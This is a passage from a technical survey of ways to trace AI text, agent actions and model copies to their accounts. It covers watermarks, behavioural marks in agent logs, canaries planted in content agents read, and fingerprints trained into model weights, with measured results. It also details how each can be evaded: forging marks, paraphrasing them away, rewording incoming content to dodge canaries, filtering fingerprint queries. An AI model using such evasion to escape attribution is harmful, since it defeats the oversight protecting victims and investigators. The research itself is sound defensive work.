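Their test with the green list on GPT-2 shows the same gap. Detection was almost perfect at 28 tokens. Naming the right account half the time took 16 tokens with 256 accounts but 61 tokens with 268 million, or 2.3 more tokens each time the number of accounts doubled. At that rate, a billion accounts would need about 66 tokens. A 40-token message from a service that size would be easy to recognise as the model's work but usually impossible to trace to an account.

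The $\log N/h$ law does not cover coalitions or edits. The method behind it has to reproduce the suspect text token by token, so changing a single word breaks the match. Li and colleagues leave open whether a method that tolerates edits would need more text. Their figure of 28 tokens is a minimum for an unaltered passage from one user, and a vendor can infer little from it about how much text it would need to trace people who are trying to avoid being traced.

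### Learning a mark and forging it

These guarantees protect innocent users because the attackers know nothing about those users' keys. If a watermark can be detected without the key, the marked text can reveal enough about the key for someone to imitate the mark.

Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, measured how often attackers could forge green-list watermarks after training on marked samples. The attackers tried to produce harmful text of a kind that the vendor's model would refuse to write. An attempt succeeded if the text was harmful and the detector accepted it as the vendor's. With 100 samples or fewer, at most 9 percent of attempts succeeded. With 10,000 samples, 79 percent succeeded for an attacker who had the vendor's own model, and 63 percent for one who had a smaller substitute.

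The victim in these tests is the vendor, which marks all its text with a single key. If each account had its own key, attackers could in principle frame an account the same way, but they would need thousands of texts from that account.

Someone can frame another user without learning to forge the marks, by pasting long passages of that user's published output into a document. The marks stay intact, so a correct trace names the account that generated the passages, even though its owner may have had nothing to do with the document.

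To defend against forgery, Aremu and colleagues give the vendor r keys instead of one. The system picks a key at random for each answer, and the detector accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one key matches. An attacker who learns from answers marked with different keys tends to reproduce several marks at once, and the detector then rejects the text.

The defence comes with a bound. If each key matches a forged text independently and with the same probability p, the chance that exactly one matches is

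$$r\,p\,(1-p)^{r-1} \le \left(1-\tfrac{1}{r}\right)^{r-1}.$$

The right-hand side is what attackers get when p = 1/r, the best value for them. It does not depend on how many samples they have collected. The next table compares it with the success rates measured on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and RealHarmfulQ.

| Keys | Upper bound | Measured, AdvBench | Measured, RealHarmfulQ |
|---|---|---|---|
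| 1 | none | 75% | 73% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 47% |
| 3 | 44% | 35% | 32% |
| 4 | 42% | 21% | 18% |
| 6 | 40% | 14% | 14% |
| 8 | 39% | 12% | 6% |

Adding keys hardly improves the bound, which levels off at 1/e, or about 37 percent. The measured rates fall much further because these attacks do not achieve the best value of p. Against another attack, which fine-tunes a model on the marked text, four keys cut the success rate from 82 to 6 percent on AdvBench and from 74 to 1 percent on RealHarmfulQ.

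The bound fails if attackers can sort their samples by key and learn one mark at a time. Attackers given samples labelled by key succeeded 65 percent of the time against four keys. Without labels, their best success rate was 62 percent against Unigram, a green-list variant that ignores the preceding words, and 45 percent against SelfHash, a variant that depends on them. The bound also assumes that the detectors are independent, which Aremu and colleagues did not test on forged texts.

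The defence causes few errors in ordinary use. With four keys, the detector rejected 3 percent of genuine texts. However, the defence does not stop someone from removing the mark. A strong paraphrasing tool made the mark unreadable in at least 88 percent of texts, whether the vendor used one key or four.

An honest user can also trigger the alarm by combining two answers in one document, since the answers may have different keys. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend treating several matches as a reason for review, not as proof of forgery. A vendor also can't simply add the exactly-one rule to the scheme of Cohen and colleagues, because any long text from a single user matches many keys in that scheme.

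### Telling accounts apart without a key

Marks that differ between accounts can also help outsiders recognise the accounts. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) describes an observer who has no keys or detector, only texts published under known names, and tries to work out who generated a new anonymous text.

The experiment gave each of 16 simulated accounts its own green-list watermark key and had them all answer the same prompts. A classifier trained on 100 labelled texts per account identified the right account 11.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. With up to 4,000 texts per account, it was right 73 percent of the time. Accuracy stayed close to chance when the texts had no watermark and when all accounts shared one key, so the classifier must have been detecting the keys and not differences in style or subject.

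In another test, the classifier looked for a single target account. It recognised all 100 of the target's texts but attributed 48 of 1,500 other texts to it, a false-positive rate of 3.2 percent. If only one text in a thousand came from the target, the classifier would wrongly flag about 32 texts for every one it flagged correctly. Aremu and colleagues also say they have not shown that thousands of labelled texts are available for a typical user, and they didn't test edited texts or larger populations.

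An undetectable watermark should stop outsiders from telling two accounts apart by their marks, because nobody without a key can distinguish either account's output from unmarked text. Aremu and colleagues expect such designs to weaken this kind of identification but did not test them. A vendor that chooses a green list for its simplicity fails to meet the main condition of the collusion theorem and may also let outsiders tell its users apart.

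People who hold the keys can trace outputs to accounts much more reliably than people who don't. Across nine text and three image watermarks, checking all 16 keys identified the right account for at least 96 percent of outputs. Vendors already know from their logs which account made each request, but those logs stay with the vendor, while the mark remains in the text wherever someone publishes it. An authority that obtained the keys for one investigation could keep using them to follow the same accounts. Changing keys regularly would limit this only if the authority did not also get the list linking old keys to new ones. Sharing a key among a group of accounts would protect their privacy better, but the vendor could then trace a text only to the group.

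### Several honest marks in one document

Marks also mix when nobody is attacking. Several agents may each write part of a report, which someone then copies into an email without any record of which agent wrote which part. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to recover that record from the text itself.

Each agent has its own key, which slightly shifts its choice of tokens. A trusted auditor holds all the keys. The auditor scores how well each token fits each agent's key, and averages each agent's scores separately over a short window that slides along the text.

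The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch. To find where one agent stops and another starts, the auditor tracks the margin between the two highest averages and keeps a running total of its deviations from its usual level. The auditor marks a boundary where the total drifts far enough, then assigns each segment to the agent that fits it best. The segments show the order in which the agents' text appears, which need not match the order in which the agents worked.

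Nian and colleagues test the method on logs of agents working in chains, stars and trees, and on transcripts with the agents' names removed or the boundaries between turns scrambled. They report that it attributes segments accurately in these conditions.

This problem is easier than tracing a coalition. The auditor chooses among a handful of agents rather than a billion accounts, and identifying one of ten takes only 2.3 nats of information, compared with 20.7 for one of a billion. It is also easier because Nian and colleagues assume that every agent applies its own mark honestly and that the text consists of continuous segments, each written by one agent. Colluding users have no reason to leave their passages in long, clean segments. Even honest agents may not produce such segments if one rewrites another's draft sentence by sentence, because the window then covers words that both chose.

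## Markers in the sequence of an agent's actions

A text watermark is in the model's wording, and an agent's log usually keeps little of that. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a social-media agent's model writes a sentence about bookmarking a post and adding a tag, but the platform records only the bookmark and the tag, so the watermark is lost. In *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which 24 of 29 commercial agent platforms showed outsiders only the final actions. They also point out that a token watermark hardly affects which tool the agent picks, because it mostly changes how the model phrases the decision.

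An agent's decision can itself carry a mark if the agent's software uses a secret key to choose among acceptable next steps. A choice between two equally likely tools can encode one bit.

### One decision in AgentMark

Huang and colleagues' system, AgentMark, prompts the model to give a probability for every possible next action, and then AgentMark selects the action. In their worked example, an agent helping someone buy a ticket assigns 40 percent to Search, 25 to Book, 15 to Pay, 12 to Check-in and 8 to Modify.

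AgentMark rewrites this uneven list as a random choice between groups, with every action in a group equally likely. Group k contains the k most probable actions, and the probability of choosing it is k times the difference between the probabilities of action k and the next most probable action.

| Group | Actions in the group | Chance of using the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | 15% |
| 2 | Search, Book | 20% |
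| 3 | Search, Book, Pay | 9% |
| 4 | Search, Book, Pay, Check-in | 16% |
| 5 | All five | 40% |

The lottery leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged. For example, check-in comes up in a quarter of the draws from group 4, which contributes 4 percent, and in a fifth of the draws from group 5, which contributes 8 percent, so its total probability is still 12 percent.

The secret key and the context of the step (its number, what the agent saw and what it did before) determine a stream of random-looking numbers. In the example, the first number selects group 5. The next two bits of the hidden identifier are 01, which a keyed mask turns into 10, or 2 in decimal. A keyed rotation adds 1, so the agent takes the action Check-in, which is at position 3, counting from zero.

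To decode the step, someone with the key and the log regenerates the same numbers, finds the same group, sees that the agent chose position 3, and reverses the rotation and the mask to get 01. The decoder therefore needs the context and the list of probabilities as well as the action. With these five probabilities, AgentMark embeds about 1.6 bits on average, out of the 2.1 bits of entropy in the choice.

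Because logs lose steps, AgentMark makes each embedded bit the parity of a keyed random selection of the identifier's bits, rather than a single bit of the identifier. Each embedded bit gives the decoder one linear equation, and the decoder can recover the identifier from any surviving steps that supply enough independent equations. With Δ more equations than the identifier has bits, recovery fails with probability at most $2^{-\Delta}$.

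Huang and colleagues tested AgentMark with the model DeepSeek-Chat on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), requests that require real web services (ToolBench) and a simulated social network. Performance barely changed, with the success rate going from 89.5 to 89.3 percent on familiar types of ALFWorld task and from 59.9 to 59.7 percent on ToolBench. A simpler scheme, which biases the agent toward half of its options, chosen with a key, cut the same ALFWorld figure to 78.8 percent.

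The equations recovered an 8-bit identifier from ToolBench logs with randomly deleted steps far more reliably than plain repetition did. However, the test used 25 logs chosen because they were long enough to hold the identifier. Rewording did much more damage than deletion. After a language model rephrased what the agent had seen, without changing any facts, the decoder recovered the right bits at only 17 percent of the marked steps. The rephrasing changes both the keyed numbers and the probabilities that the model outputs.

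### Marks that depend on recent actions

A scheme that ties its keyed choices to step numbers loses its place after one deletion, because every later action moves up by one. The sequential scheme of An and colleagues ties them to the agent's last three actions instead. From those three actions the key derives eight random subsets of the available options, and the software favours options that belong to many of them:

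$$P'(b) \propto P(b)\,e^{\gamma s(b)/8}.$$

Here P(b) is the agent's own probability for action b, s(b) is the number of subsets that contain b, and γ sets the strength of the bias. The paper uses γ = 2, which multiplies the probability of an action in all eight subsets by about 7.4 relative to that of an action in none.

The detector checks each action in the log against the subsets determined by the three preceding actions and counts the matches. It then repeats the count with 1,000 random keys to estimate how many matches would occur by chance. Deleting an action can disrupt at most four of these checks for each of the eight subsets, and the detector can still use the rest of the log.

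With three small models on the same three benchmarks, the true key beat all 1,000 random keys in eight of the nine combinations, and the ninth had a p-value of 0.010. When An and colleagues deleted actions, detection stayed nearly perfect with a few percent missing and declined gradually as they deleted up to half. They leave substituted actions and rewording to future work.

These tests must have pooled many runs, because the score gap that An and colleagues predict for ToolBench requires at least 386 scored actions, and they allowed at most six steps per request. The mark also carries no identifier, so it shows only that someone used a particular key.

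The paper says that the agent remains as useful as before but reports no success rates. These rates matter because the paper's software raises every probability below 20 percent to 20 percent before it applies the bias, which gives actions that the agent had nearly ruled out a real chance of being chosen.

### A second mark for a reseller's log

In *TRACE*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a reseller that passes off a provider's agent as its own. The reseller may want to remove the provider's mark, and it can edit every log before anyone else sees it. They argue that one mark isn't enough, because a key tied to position fails when records disappear and a key tied to content fails when someone rewrites them. TRACE therefore puts two marks on each run.

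One way to mark an agent is through its choice of actions. A key and the agent's previous actions determine a number $r_b$ between 0 and 1 for every option b, and the agent takes the option with the largest $r_b^{1/P(b)}$. This preserves the agent's probabilities exactly, but the chosen options tend to have high numbers, which someone with the key can recompute and add up into a score. Gao and colleagues prove that a decision adds at least half its entropy to the expected score, so a decision with no real alternative adds nothing.

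The other mark is in the number of log entries, which doesn't change when the entries are rewritten. The software uses a second key to pick about half of the decisions by position, and adds a redundant entry to the log after each one.

The agent marked with TRACE succeeded about as often as the unmarked agent, on 83.6 percent of familiar ALFWorld tasks against 82.4 percent, and on 76.6 percent of ToolBench tasks against 77.2 percent. Marking added 11 or 12 log entries per ALFWorld task. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a single ALFWorld run was enough to identify the provider's agent 87 to 94 percent of the time with the choice mark and 85 to 86 percent of the time with the count mark. A single ToolBench run was too short to identify the agent, and the count mark needed ten runs combined.

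Gao and colleagues then damaged ToolBench logs, pooling about 120 runs for each score. The threshold for detection was 2.

| Damage to the log | Choice mark | Count mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 14.3 |
| 70% of observation records deleted | 4.1 | Below 2 |
| Every recorded action replaced by a plausible alternative | −3.5 | 14.3 |

Both marks fell below the threshold together only under heavy combined damage, such as 70 percent deletion with at least 60 percent of the actions replaced. AgentMark's decoder got only 34 percent of the bits right, worse than guessing, when every recorded action in the logs was replaced.

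In the deletion test, Gao and colleagues removed only the records of what the agent observed. They assume a reseller can't drop or invent decisions, because the provider has its own record of what ran. A provider with records that complete could often settle the dispute by looking up the run. TRACE also carries no identifier, so it can confirm whose agent produced a log but not which customer was using it.

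### Finding the edited part of a run

*TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates identification from tamper detection for coding agents, which leave a trail of searches, file reads, edits and tests. The two tasks have different requirements, since an identifier should survive changes and a tamper alarm should detect even the slightest one.

The identifier has six bits, enough for 64 deployments. The key selects about 30 percent of file names. When the agent first reads one of those files, the software chooses between two similar read commands. Each choice supplies one parity equation, as in AgentMark. Each equation is tied to a file name rather than a step number, so extra steps don't shift it.

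For the alarm, the software inserts extra read commands as seals. It uses a keyed checksum of the preceding stretch of work to choose each seal from twelve kinds, so an altered stretch has about a one-in-twelve chance of still matching its seal. Further seals cover pairs of stretches and the end of the run.

Zeng and colleagues tested three coding agents with three models on three lists of 50 programming tasks, and recovered the identifier from all 27 batches of 50 runs. After they inserted, deleted or replaced 20 percent of the actions at random, recovery rates were still between 96.3 and 100 percent. When they changed 50 percent, the lowest rate was 76.5 percent. But when a simulated attacker knew which reads carried the identifier and deleted 30 percent of them, they could recover the identifier from only 10 of the 27 batches. Every test used the same identifier, so the recovery rates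 for the other 63 identifiers are unknown.

The seals detected 95.5 to 100 percent of single edits. When the edit was random, the alarm pointed to a region containing it 95.8 percent of the time, but the typical region was 15 actions long, and runs averaged only about 41 actions. Marked agents solved 26.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 26.3 percent for unmarked agents. The seals added about seven actions per run on one of the agents, SWE-agent.

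### Nobody has tested a coalition

None of the four papers tests attackers who compare or splice runs from several differently marked agents. Huang and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the scheme to future work, An and colleagues test only deletion, and the adversary in TRACE is a single reseller. Zeng and colleagues exclude splicing between runs and batches that mix identifiers. None of the papers reports a test with reordered steps.

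The two schemes that carry an identifier use it as a serial number, with no fingerprinting code to protect it. If a log combined AgentMark runs from two accounts, some of its equations would describe one account's identifier and some the other's. A large set of equations would almost certainly contain contradictions, causing the trace to fail, but a small set might agree on an identifier that belongs to neither account. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of extra equations in a test of false positives. When unmarked logs supplied exactly as many equations as the identifier had bits, they passed the consistency check 60.6 percent of the time. Eight more equations cut this to 0.4 percent.

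A fingerprinting code would also need some form of the marking assumption, which nobody has established for actions. Attackers can't easily line up two runs to look for differences, because even an unchanged agent's runs diverge. Huang and colleagues had an unchanged agent repeat the same ALFWorld tasks and compared its probabilities on a scale where 0 means identical. The difference was 0.08 at the first step and averaged 0.46 over the whole run. But an operator who controls the agent's software may be able to overrule any choice, including one that all the marked copies would make.

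### How much one run can hold

The best possible code needs about 4,100 positions to trace ten attackers among a million users. The next table compares that length with the number of bits AgentMark embedded per task. Gao and colleagues measured the figures for GPT-5.4-mini, and Huang and colleagues measured the rest. The ALFWorld figures are for familiar types of task.

| Model | ToolBench, bits per task | Tasks to fill 4,100 positions | ALFWorld, bits per task | Tasks to fill 4,100 positions |
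|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.9 | 830 | 25.5 | 160 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.1 | 2,000 | 80.6 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.7 | 2,400 | 53.9 | 76 |

These counts are minimums because they assume that no step is lost and no position repeats. The robust code from the earlier example needs about 101,000 positions, which would take about 4,000 ALFWorld tasks with DeepSeek-Chat. The shortage comes more from the tasks than from AgentMark. Gao and colleagues found that the agent had a real choice in only about 1.4 decisions per ToolBench task, and in 23 to 25 per ALFWorld task.

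A single session can still help identify an account if nobody colludes. Singling out one of a million accounts takes 20 bits, and eight more keep false positives below 1 percent. A long run can hold these 28 bits, but a ToolBench run holds at most 5, which could distinguish about 30 accounts. Even the 80.6 bits in the table are too few against a coalition, because the formula for the largest coalition a code can handle gives 1.4 attackers, and a coalition has at least two.

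Some sessions are much longer than those in these benchmarks. The log that Hugging Face recovered after its break-in had more than 17,000 actions. At DeepSeek-Chat's average of 0.5 to 1.3 bits per step, it could have held 4,100 positions. But Hugging Face had only the attacker's actions, and AgentMark's decoder also needs the probabilities behind each choice. Those would be in the operator's records, if the operator kept them.

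Otherwise the investigator has to pool many runs, and first needs some reason to think they belong together. Zeng and colleagues assume the grouping is known.

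## Markers planted in what an agent reads

An outsider can plant a canary in content that an agent will read, even after harm has begun. Unlike marking the agent's actions, this does not require help from whoever runs its software, and an operator who means harm has no reason to give that help.

The underlying task, which Chocron and colleagues call agent attribution, is to find the operator responsible for an AI agent from an interaction that the agent produced. Neither the victim, who sees the agent's behaviour, nor the vendor, who sees the operator's account, can link the two alone.

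A canary is meant to produce deliberately the kind of link that turned up by luck after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, alerts on OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and this match suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

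Standards groups are working on ways for agents to identify themselves. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at IETF 127, a meeting of the body that writes the internet's technical standards. But this approach depends on operators setting up their agents to present an identity, and the operators most worth tracing are the least likely to do so.

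### From a planted signal to an account

In the protocol of Chocron and colleagues, an authority acts for the victims. It could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another body that vendors have agreed to deal with. There are four steps:

1. The authority draws up a universe of n canaries that would fit naturally into the content the agent reads. It picks k of them at random, keeps the choice secret, and works them into that content.
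2. It records when the agent read the content, and adds a margin on either side for delays and differences between clocks.
3. It sends the k canaries, the time window and a threshold m to each participating vendor.
4. The vendor checks every session that was active in the window and counts how many of the k canaries appear in the model's input. Sessions with at least m are candidates, which the vendor ranks. It can then warn or suspend the account, or pass the result to the authority.

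The vendor runs the search itself, so the authority doesn't see other customers' sessions. The same search could reveal whose assistant had read a particular page, so it matters a lot who may request one. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor is honest, accepts only authorised requests and keeps a record of them.

Planting is easiest when the agent accepts incoming contact. For example, someone talking to a scam agent can put the canaries in a reply. If nobody can contact the agent, the authority has to guess where it will go next, plant canaries there, and add a trigger that records when something reads them. A wrong guess does not cause a false accusation, but the authority misses the trace. Canaries on a public page also mark every agent that reads them during the window, including innocent ones.

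The authority may not know which vendor to ask. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that draw out an attacking agent's habits. They identified the model from 15 candidates about 90 percent of the time, and the software around it from four candidates in 92 percent of runs. This method can't identify an account, but it could shorten the list of vendors to contact.

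The protocol doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own hardware, because there is no vendor to contact and no outside log. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it could not tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one, which anybody can download. Hugging Face had itself analyzed the attack with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers, which shows that capable agents can do serious work without any vendor seeing it.

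### Exact strings and recognisable properties

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, that the vendor finds with an ordinary text search. When an honest operator's agent passed its input straight to the model, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had planted in conversations and test server responses.

Ordinary processing can lose the string before it reaches the model. Speech recognition may mistranscribe a code, and an agent may drop the string when it summarises a long page or compresses its earlier messages, so where the string is placed affects whether it survives. When a language model extracted the text of marked web pages, the eight best of 30 lexical canaries each survived more than 60 percent of the time.

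An operator who wants to evade tracing can have all incoming content reworded, which destroys exact matches without anyone having to find the canary. In one experiment, cruder filtering lowered an agent's success rate on a set of hacking challenges from 46 percent without a filter to 27 percent when a filter removed strings that looked like identifiers, and to 9 percent when the filter targeted canaries. But Chocron and colleagues don't count this drop as protection, because rewording can remove the string and leave the meaning intact.

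Semantic canaries are markers for use against hostile operators, and the vendor recognises them by meaning, style or structure. For example, a caller might keep asking rhetorical questions, or a web page might read like the site of a local business. The vendor detects these properties with a classifier that reads either the session's text or the model's internal activations. Many callers ask rhetorical questions, so the vendor looks for a combination of properties rather than identifying a session by just one.

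The universe of semantic canaries has to meet four conditions:

- It is large compared with k, so that the secret subset could be any of a great many.
- Its members occur naturally at similar rates, so that no few of them stand out.
- Each looks ordinary where the authority plants it.
- Each carries information that the agent needs, so that removing it harms the agent's work.

To build a universe, Chocron and colleagues had a language model propose candidates for each setting. They estimated how often each candidate occurs in 500 unmarked items and dropped the rarest and the most common.

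### Five canaries out of thirty

In their tests on conversations, the universe has n = 30 properties. With k = 5, the authority's secret subset is one of

$$\binom{30}{5} = 142{,}506.$$

If the vendor requires m = 3 matches, it misses a marked session when at least k − m + 1 = 3 of the five planted properties have disappeared. An attacker who doesn't know the subset must suppress n − m + 1 = 28 of the 30 properties to be certain of evading detection, because any three that remain might all belong to the subset.

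Certainty is a high standard, though. If the attacker suppresses a fixed set of s properties, chosen without knowledge of the draw, the chance of a missed trace is

$$\sum_{\ell=3}^{5} \frac{\binom{s}{\ell}\binom{30-s}{5-\ell}}{\binom{30}{5}}.$$

| Properties suppressed | Chance of a missed trace |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 20 | 81% |
| 25 | 98% |
| 28 | 100% |

An attacker who accepts even odds needs to suppress only half of the universe. The formula also assumes that suppression always works and the vendor's detector makes no mistakes.

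The secret draw also limits false matches. If an unmarked conversation happens to have six of the 30 properties, the vendor flags it only when at least three of those six are in the secret subset, which is true of 4.1 percent of possible draws. An attacker who tried to avoid tracing by abandoning every conversation with three or more of the 30 properties would always lose this one. The protocol's defence depends on that difference, and it weakens when unmarked conversations have more of the properties. A conversation with 12 of them matches 30 percent of draws.

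### Results in three settings

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on three kinds of agent.

The communication agent talks with people, as a scam bot or support bot does. The researchers generated 200,000 twelve-turn conversations and planted writing habits in the human side, such as giving needlessly precise figures.

The web agent collects pages. Canaries were planted in 10,000 real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and about 200,000 others served as the unmarked comparison. The pages fell into 28 categories, including hobby sites, government notices and shop catalogues.

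The cyber agent runs on a small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, and tries to break into practice websites. There were 15 challenges, and the same 28 kinds of page served as canaries. The researchers measured false matches on 150 unmarked sessions.

The next table gives the results with five planted canaries. The informed attacker knows the whole universe but not the secret subset.

| Setting | Matches required | Recovered, no attack | Recovered after general rewording | Recovered after informed rewriting | False matches |
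|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Communication | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewording did little damage to the markers except in conversations. Informed rewriting made four out of five marked conversations untraceable but had little effect on web pages. Chocron and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. A web page shows its purpose in its menus, headings, text and metadata, so some evidence survives, while a short conversation may show a habit only once.

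False matches are most common for web pages, at about one unmarked page in ten. Requiring all five canaries for a match cuts this rate to 2.0 percent but lowers recovery without an attack to 86.3 percent.

These figures are less certain than they look. The marked web and cyber examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more to read. Without a comparison at equal length, it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the canaries. The cyber row covers only 28 marked sessions, so 96.4 percent is 27 sessions and 71.4 percent is 20. In that setting the researchers also discarded any marked page on which the detector found none of the planted properties, and they chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing how each option performed.

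False matches in the cyber setting were also more common than chance would suggest. An unmarked session triggered the detector for 6.3 of the 28 properties on average. If properties occurred independently, a rule of five matches out of seven would wrongly flag about 0.8 percent of unmarked sessions, but the measured rate was 3.8 percent. Some sessions evidently trigger the detector for many properties at once. Choosing properties with similar individual rates, as the second condition requires, does not prevent this, so Chocron and colleagues give no general bound on false matches.

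*Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, a small, unsigned and undated follow-up, examined the choice of k and m using 200 synthetic chats and a detector that only looks for keywords. After rewording, a rule of two matches out of two recovered 47.5 percent of marked chats, two out of three recovered 78.5 percent, and three out of three recovered 32 percent. If each canary survives independently with a probability of 0.69, the three rules should recover 48, 77 and 33 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the differences between them. None of the rules produced a false match in 200 unmarked chats, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-match rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

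Planting more canaries also helped against informed rewriting. Chocron and colleagues still recovered 47 percent when they planted nine canaries in a conversation and required four matches.

### What evasion costs

The case for semantic canaries depends on evasion seriously hindering the attacker. Chocron and colleagues measured how much evasion would damage the agent's task and how much ordinary traffic an attacker would have to give up.

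In conversations with nine canaries, informed rewriting made messages 2.1 times as long and lost 28 percent of named entities and 27 percent of numbers. A scam agent that loses more than a quarter of the names and figures its victim mentions will probably be less convincing, although the study didn't measure this. In the cyber setting, informed rewriting cut the share of successful attempts from 39 to 17 percent with six canaries, and from 31 to 9 percent with seven.

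With five canaries, the number used in the main results, informed rewriting did not visibly reduce the agent's success. The agent succeeded in seven of 28 attempts with rewriting and six of 28 without it. Even without rewriting, the solve rate varied with the number of canaries, from 46 percent on unmarked pages to 50 percent with three canaries and 21 percent with five. Differences of that size are mostly noise in such small samples. Chocron and colleagues say their solve-rate figures can't be matched to the drops in recovery because the two come from different values of k.

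It is also unclear whether removing the canaries caused the damage. The fourth condition says that each canary should carry information the agent needs, but in the cyber tests the researchers kept the canaries outside the forms, links and data needed to solve the challenge. The agent could have solved it without any of them. A second copy of the same small model did the rewriting, and side effects of that rewriting probably lowered the solve rates. A stronger model might do less harm.

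The evidence on lost traffic is better. Here the attacker knows the universe, k and m, and abandons every session that contains at least m properties from the universe. This prevents every match but also discards unmarked sessions.

| Setting | Matches required | Marked sessions the vendor recovers if nobody evades | False matches | Unmarked sessions the attacker discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 84.0% |
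| Web | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 45.9% |
| Cyber | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.80% | 42.7% |

How much this harms attackers depends on their business. A scam operation that drops 84 percent of its conversations loses most of its income, but someone who scrapes web pages in bulk may be able to do without half of them.

### How the secret subset differs from a fingerprinting code

The planted subset resembles a codeword in a fingerprinting code. It can be written as a secret, randomly drawn string of 30 symbols with a 1 in five places. Like a robust code, the threshold allows for losses. It requires three matches out of five, so the vendor can still trace a session after two of the planted properties are lost. Innocent sessions have some protection against being wrongly traced because they were written without knowledge of which properties were drawn.

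An issuer using a fingerprinting code searches many codewords for one that resembles a leaked copy, whereas a vendor using canaries searches many sessions for one that resembles a single codeword. A slightly longer fingerprinting code can serve many more accounts, but with a fixed set of canaries, the number of false matches grows in proportion to the number of sessions searched. If 10,000 sessions were active in the window, a false-match rate of 1.5 percent would produce about 150 innocent candidates, and a rate of 0.20 percent would produce 20.

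Measured in bits, as for action markers, singling out one of a million accounts takes 20 bits, and a semantic canary with a false-match rate of 1.5 percent provides about six. The time window has to provide the rest, narrowing the search to about 67 sessions before the vendor could expect only one false match. For a large vendor, semantic canaries therefore serve to shorten a list of suspects, which is how Chocron and colleagues describe the output. A long random string can identify a session outright, but only if the operator doesn't remove or change it.

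The proofs about coalitions don't apply here either. They rely on the marking assumption, and an operator that rewrites incoming content can break that assumption by altering any property, including one it has seen in only one version.

The study and its appendices do not include an attacker who compares several marked interactions. The study's description of the attacker allows rewriting software that remembers earlier inputs, but no test or calculation uses that memory. The formula for suppression covers only a fixed set of properties, and Chocron and colleagues state that it does not represent every adaptive attacker. An operator whose agents meet marked content many times might learn something from the differences. Drawing a new subset for each interaction should limit how much the operator learns, since knowing one draw does not help predict the next.

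The rule that code length must grow with the square of the coalition's size applies to codewords spread over many copies, whose holders mix them. It has no obvious counterpart for an agent that reads one marked page after another, so an authority can't use it to decide how many canaries to plant. Nobody has yet measured how many marked interactions an attacker would need to compare to identify the secret subset.

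## Markers in licensed copies of model weights

Canaries can't trace a licensee that runs a model on its own hardware, where the vendor can't log its use, so the marker has to be in the model file itself. Of all the carriers, licensed copies are the most similar to the film reviewers' versions. Licensees with differently marked copies can compare the weights number by number, ask each model the same question, or average the weights to make a new model.

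The evidence available to the owner depends on how the copy surfaces. Mistral's leaked model appeared as a file, so Mistral could inspect every weight. If a host sells access to a stolen model as an online service, the owner sees only the model's answers.

### Secret queries and trained responses

When the owner of a model can query a suspected copy but not inspect its weights, the usual marker is a fingerprint, which is a secret query paired with an unusual response. Before delivering a copy, the owner fine-tunes it (trains it further) on a list of these pairs. To check a suspicious service, the owner sends the queries as an ordinary customer and counts how many of the trained responses come back. Similar training can lock a capability behind a password, but a fingerprint only identifies the copy.

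In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) studied how many query-response pairs a model can hold. Their queries are natural English sentences of 16 tokens, because a host could easily filter out strings of random words. The response is a single token that makes sense after the query but is unlikely there. To choose it, they rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones, which together account for 80 percent of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. The unmarked model gives the chosen token a probability of 1.4 percent on average.

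The random pick limits false matches. The output of a model without the marker doesn't depend on which of the three tokens the owner drew, so it matches any given pair at most a third of the time. The chance that it matches all 20 pairs is at most about one in 3.5 billion.

Nasery and colleagues trained 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, without much loss on standard tests. With an earlier method that also used natural queries, performance dropped sharply after 256 pairs. A host that fine-tunes its copy erases some of the pairs. In a copy that started with 8,192, a little over 60 percent survived. Testing also uses up pairs, because a host that learns a secret query can filter it out. Nasery and colleagues advise owners to assume that a query becomes public once they have used it in a test.

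### Giving each pair to a random subset of copies

If each copy has its own pairs of secret queries and trained responses, hosts who cooperate can find them by comparing answers. When a secret query arrives, one copy gives its trained response and the others give an ordinary one. The hosts can then recognize the query and return the ordinary answer or none at all.

To prevent this, Nasery and colleagues let copies share pairs. The owner trains each of M pairs into each of N copies independently with probability p. To trace a service, the owner sends it all M queries. Each time the service returns a trained response, every copy that contains that pair gains one point. The owner then names the copy with the highest score.

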